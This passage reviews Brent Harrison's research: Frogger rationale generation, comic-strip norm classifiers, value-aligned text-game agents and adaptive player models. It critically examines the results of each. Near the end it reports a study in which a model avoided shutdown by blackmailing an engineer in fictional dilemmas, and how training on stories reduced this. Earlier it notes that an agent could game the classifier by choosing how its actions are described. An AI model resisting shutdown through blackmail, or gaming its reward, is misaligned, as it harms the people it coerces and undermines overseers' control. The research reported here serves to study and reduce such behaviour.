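Besides the safety paper *Enter the Matrix*, Harrison and Riedl worked in 2017 on a project that did the reverse of Quixote by turning an agent's actions into words. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes a program trained to explain moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Upol Ehsan and Harrison are its first two authors, and it already lists Harrison's affiliation as the University of Kentucky.

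*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), with Harrison as fourth author, continued this work with explanations from real players. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused after every move so that they could explain it aloud. The researchers used the resulting 2,000-plus moves and explanations to train a neural network of a kind common in machine translation. It translates the state of the game and the latest move into an explanation of a sentence or two.

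They built two versions. The focused version received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog and tended to give short explanations about the next step, such as moving right to avoid cars. The complete version received the whole board and gave longer explanations that sounded more like planning.

In one experiment, 65 people watched videos of five moves, each with explanations from both versions, and then chose between the two styles. The answers to each question add up to 63.

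| Question | Focused | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had just made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

About three-quarters of people preferred the complete version, and the differences are too large to be chance. But Ehsan and colleagues say that a rationale need not reveal how the agent made its decision, and that they gave up some accuracy to get quick explanations that non-experts can follow. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether the explanations matched an agent's reasons.

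The researchers had found that an agent can learn to play Frogger well while seeing only a small window around the frog. An explanation based on the whole board can therefore mention a log that such an agent never saw. This is more worrying because people preferred the longer, complete explanations and had more confidence in an agent that gave them. Some of that confidence would be misplaced for an agent that saw only the small window.

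## What has he researched, taught and said at Kentucky?

Quixote needed new stories for every situation, since stories about a pharmacy don't teach an agent how to behave in a post office. At Kentucky, Harrison looked for a more general method with Riedl, Md Sultan Al Nahian of Kentucky and Spencer Frazier of Georgia Tech. They wanted a *normative prior*, a model that learns which behaviour people find acceptable before the agent starts training on its task, so that the same model could guide agents in many tasks.

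### Learning manners from a comic strip

Stories rarely state which behaviour in them is good, so a program that learns from them needs labels. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues took the labels from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that dates from 1940 and runs in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. In everyday situations, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Because manners have changed since 1940, the researchers used strips published between 1995 and 2017, from which they took 1,387 sentences. They labelled Gallant's actions "normative" (conforming to social norms) and Goofus's "non-normative". They also replaced the names with pronouns, so that a program couldn't classify the sentences by looking for the word "Goofus".

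They trained four kinds of program on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text how a word's meaning depends on the words around it. It classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly, up from 61.4% before it was trained on any of the comic. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

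The test probably measures agreement with the writers of one comic strip rather than understanding of manners. BERT had been trained on almost 700 of their sentences, which may explain why it scored higher than people.

A prior also has to work on text unrelated to the comic. Frazier and colleagues tested this on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction such as Star Wars. Five online workers labelled each sentence. The last column of this table, calculated from the paper's error rates, shows the score of a program that always gives the more common label.

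| Source | BERT, comic only | XLNet (a similar model), comic only | Best after extra training on the source | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

Frazier and colleagues conclude that the comic alone gives a strong prior, but these figures only weakly support this. On *Plotto*, BERT was right no more often than a program that ignores the sentence, although it did pick out some sentences of each kind. XLNet did clearly better than such a program on science fiction but much worse on *Plotto*. Someone with a new task and no labels would therefore not know which model to trust. Extra training gave much better results, but it requires labels from the new task, which the prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

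The test also left out the difficult cases, because the researchers discarded sentences on which the workers disagreed. This cut *Plotto* from 900 sentences to 555 and the science fiction from 800 to 445. The researchers also asked workers whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which isn't quite the same as whether it is wrong. For example, a pickpocket who picks a pocket is doing something wrong but not surprising.

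So the classifier only tests whether a sentence resembles descriptions of Gallant more than descriptions of Goofus. Because it processes one sentence at a time, it can't determine whether an action is right, or even acceptable in its situation. "He took the money from the table" could describe a thief or a waiter. Frazier and colleagues say that the norms it learns are Western and specifically American, and that other societies could retrain the model on their own stories. They also point out that swapping the labels would produce a model that rates bad behaviour above good.

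### Rewarding an agent for manners

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the comic-trained BERT classifier with agents in text games, where each action has a description that the classifier can judge. The game supplies a reward for the task, and the classifier supplies two scores, one for "acceptable" and one for "unacceptable", so the task's designer can leave judgments about acceptable behavior to the classifier.

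The researchers combined the two signals in three ways:

- **Positive agent:** reward = task reward × acceptable
- **Mixed agent:** reward = task reward × (acceptable − unacceptable)
- **Shaped agent:** new preference for an action = old preference × (acceptable − unacceptable)

The shaped agent learns only from the task reward, but the classifier changes which action the agent picks. Suppose a post office clerk has a preference of 2 for stamping a form and 1 for helping a customer. Under the usual conversion of preferences into probabilities, the clerk helps 27% of the time. If the classifier scores stamping at 0.5 and helping at 1.5, multiplying the preferences by these scores gives 1 and 1.5, and the clerk helps 62% of the time.

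The formula has the odd side effect of making an unattractive action attractive when the classifier rejects it, because a preference of −2 multiplied by a verdict of −1 gives +2.

Al Nahian and colleagues built three small worlds to test the agents. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a team game and can be kind or rude along the way without affecting the task. All the agents learned the task. About 40% of the positive and shaped agents' actions counted as normative, while an ordinary agent learned that such actions were unnecessary. However, the paper defines normative actions as all those that the task doesn't need and that don't make it fail, which, taken literally, would include annoying a teammate.

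Superhero World is a better test because beating an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than doing favours and talking the robbers into surrender. The ordinary agent learned to favour violence. The positive and mixed agents almost always took the peaceful route, and the shaped agent took it more often than not. Here the prior led to the behaviour a designer would want without a hand-written penalty for shooting people.

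In Clerk World, helping a customer or colleague makes one of the forms worthless. Only the shaped agent helped much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score. Whether this is good behaviour depends on what the post office needs, since a clerk who neglects most of the forms is not doing the job. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the other two agents didn't help because the reward for helping was too small to make up for the lost forms. But by the published formulas, those agents seem to have received no reward for helping, because the formulas multiply the task reward by the verdict, and the task reward for helping is zero.

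The classifier itself was the weakest part. Online workers had written three descriptions of each action, and these were its average levels of confidence:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

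The model rated walking south as worse than shooting people. The wording of the action descriptions also affected the results. With one of the three sets of descriptions, the mixed agent in Superhero World went back to a mixture of peaceful and violent actions. An agent that can choose how to describe its own actions could exploit this. Al Nahian and colleagues warn against using models like theirs in the real world.

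### Which principle did Goofus break?

In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the principle behind each strip, such as politeness or patience, because a verdict of "unacceptable" doesn't show what was wrong. They asked workers to describe in their own words which principle a character had followed or broken. The researchers then sorted the answers for 772 strips into 13 groups, which they later merged into eight.

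| | 13 principles: first choice right | 13 principles: in top three | 8 principles: first choice right | 8 principles: in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 32.3% | 52.9% | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| People | 13.9% | 36.9% | 23.5% | 49.0% |

Random guessing would get 7.7% of first choices right with 13 principles and 12.5% with eight. Adding the pictures made the model slightly worse.

The model again scored higher than people, but the comparison isn't fair because the model had trained on 617 labelled strips before its test on 155 others, while the people judged only one strip for each principle, without practice. Their low score is mostly a reason to doubt the labels. If Gallant helps a classmate carry books, "cooperation", "assistiveness" and "friendliness" are all sensible answers, but only one counts as correct. People can agree that Goofus behaved badly without agreeing on which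 rule he broke, so a yes-or-no label hides a lot of disagreement.

### Later work on training with stories

These papers date from an early period of language models. Current models can process a whole situation and generate reasons for a judgement, so the single-sentence limit no longer applies. The classifier is now more dated than the idea of using stories.

Riedl's group continued without Harrison. In *Story Shaping* (2023), Peng, Cui and colleagues needed only one story per task, while Harrison and Riedl's method had needed dozens. Their program breaks the story into facts, such as "you drink coffee", and rewards the agent for making them true in the game. It adds this reward to the game's score instead of multiplying the two, so it can reward actions that earn no points in the game. In a game about getting to work, an agent given a story about a morning routine took about 16 steps,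 while an ordinary agent took 7. Both won every time. When people compared the two, 64% thought the agent with the story showed more common sense and 9% thought the ordinary agent did. Other stories made agents behave recognisably like thieves and thugs, so the choice of story matters as much as it did for Quixote.

Peng and colleagues cite Harrison's work with Riedl and the first two norm papers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has similarities to Harrison's research but no documented link to it, and its main text doesn't mention him or Riedl. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and they wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers suspected that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had read about AIs,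 including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

They therefore had a model write new stories in which AIs behave well, and trained on them together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. With this method, the model learns directly from the text, which includes the character's reasons for acting, whereas Quixote turns the plot into rewards.

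The reasons seem to matter, and labels like those from *Goofus & Gallant* contain none. In a separate experiment, training on examples in which the AI simply avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples with more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. But Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories helped, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

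### Players who change their minds

Harrison has returned to games research, working with Anton Vinogradov at Kentucky. They study a problem that can arise in any game that adapts to its player. If the experience manager, the software that adapts the game, predicts that a player likes combat, it sends monsters. The player kills them because they are in the way, and the software treats the kills as further evidence that the player likes combat, so a player who has grown tired of fighting may have no way to show it.

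In *Using Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models* (2022), Vinogradov and Harrison had the manager add small "distractions" that don't matter to the plot, such as a book to read. The manager treats each kind of distraction as one arm of a slot machine, with a reward of 1 if the player uses it and 0 if not. One of their bandit methods offers a random kind 20% of the time and otherwise offers the kind that has worked best so far. This lets the manager learn what the player wants now without cluttering the game.

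They tested this on simulated players in a seven-room text game. After a change of taste, a player chose a new favourite activity 11 times out of 15. The researchers measured the distance between the player model and the player's real preferences, where zero is a perfect match. For goal-focused players whose new favourite was missing from the game, the distance was 0.585 with random distractions and about 0.08 with the bandits. The bandits made little difference to these players when the game already offered what they wanted. The experiment assumed that the manager knew a change had happened. The two researchers worked on detecting such changes in a 2023 paper.

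In a 2024 follow-up, *Using Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, Vinogradov and Harrison offered two or three distractions at once, which worked better on simulated players. They also recruited 30 people, using the results from 29, and told them to prefer diplomacy for 20 turns and then switch to crafting. The player model moved towards crafting much as it had in the simulations. This shows that the method can follow people who change their behaviour on request, which is easier than detecting boredom. Early participants had learned to ignore the distractions because they never led to anything, so the researchers added small prizes. A player may then pick up some iron for the prize rather than from an interest in crafting.

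At Kentucky, Harrison has also worked with Kshitija Taywade and Judy Goldsmith on how agents learn in markets, and with Tingting Yu on software testing.

### Teaching AI

The bachelor's degree in AI that Harrison helped design took its first students in autumn 2026. WEKU reported that there were about 30 and that he hopes for about 200. The degree covers programming, machine learning and statistics, and every student must take a course in AI ethics. Harrison told WEKU that it was not a degree in how to use ChatGPT, and that graduates should still be able to get ordinary computer science jobs. In the University of Kentucky's *‘AI is the future’* (2026), he says that he discusses the ethical implications of each new AI topic he teaches.

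He is also one of four leaders of a project to design AI courses for undergraduates in any subject, including those who can't program. The National Science Foundation has given Kentucky and three other institutions $1.85 million for the project, according to the University of Kentucky's *UK leads national effort to expand AI access for undergrads* (2026).

### What he says about AI

Explaining the reason for the degree, Harrison told WEKU that there is "too much money" in AI and that the people making the decisions "don't know how the systems work", so they may be optimising for the wrong thing. He hopes that educating the public will lead to better decisions and put AI on a good path.

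Education is a reasonable way to address ignorance, but it does less about financial incentives. An executive who understands a system well may still release it too early because a competitor is about to release one. Education is also slow, since the people in charge now are not undergraduates. Harrison seems to expect graduates to advise them. When the university announced the degree, he said he wanted students to be ready to "shape policy and help decision-makers make informed choices", but he didn't say which policies.

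He told Hogsten, in *AI degree sees first full enrollment surge at UK*, that employers would find that AI is best used as a "productivity multiplier" rather than a replacement for workers. He corrected himself to say that he thought this was the best use, so it is partly a hope. The two uses are also harder to separate than he suggests, because if AI lets each worker do twice as much, an employer can produce more with the same staff or the same amount with half of them.

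He also said that every use of AI has a cost, and that students should learn to weigh it against the result they hope to get. The University of Kentucky's *‘UK at the Half’* (2025) is a page about a radio interview on the university's partnership with Microsoft. It shows a photograph of Harrison but doesn't name the speaker, so it isn't evidence of his views on the partnership.
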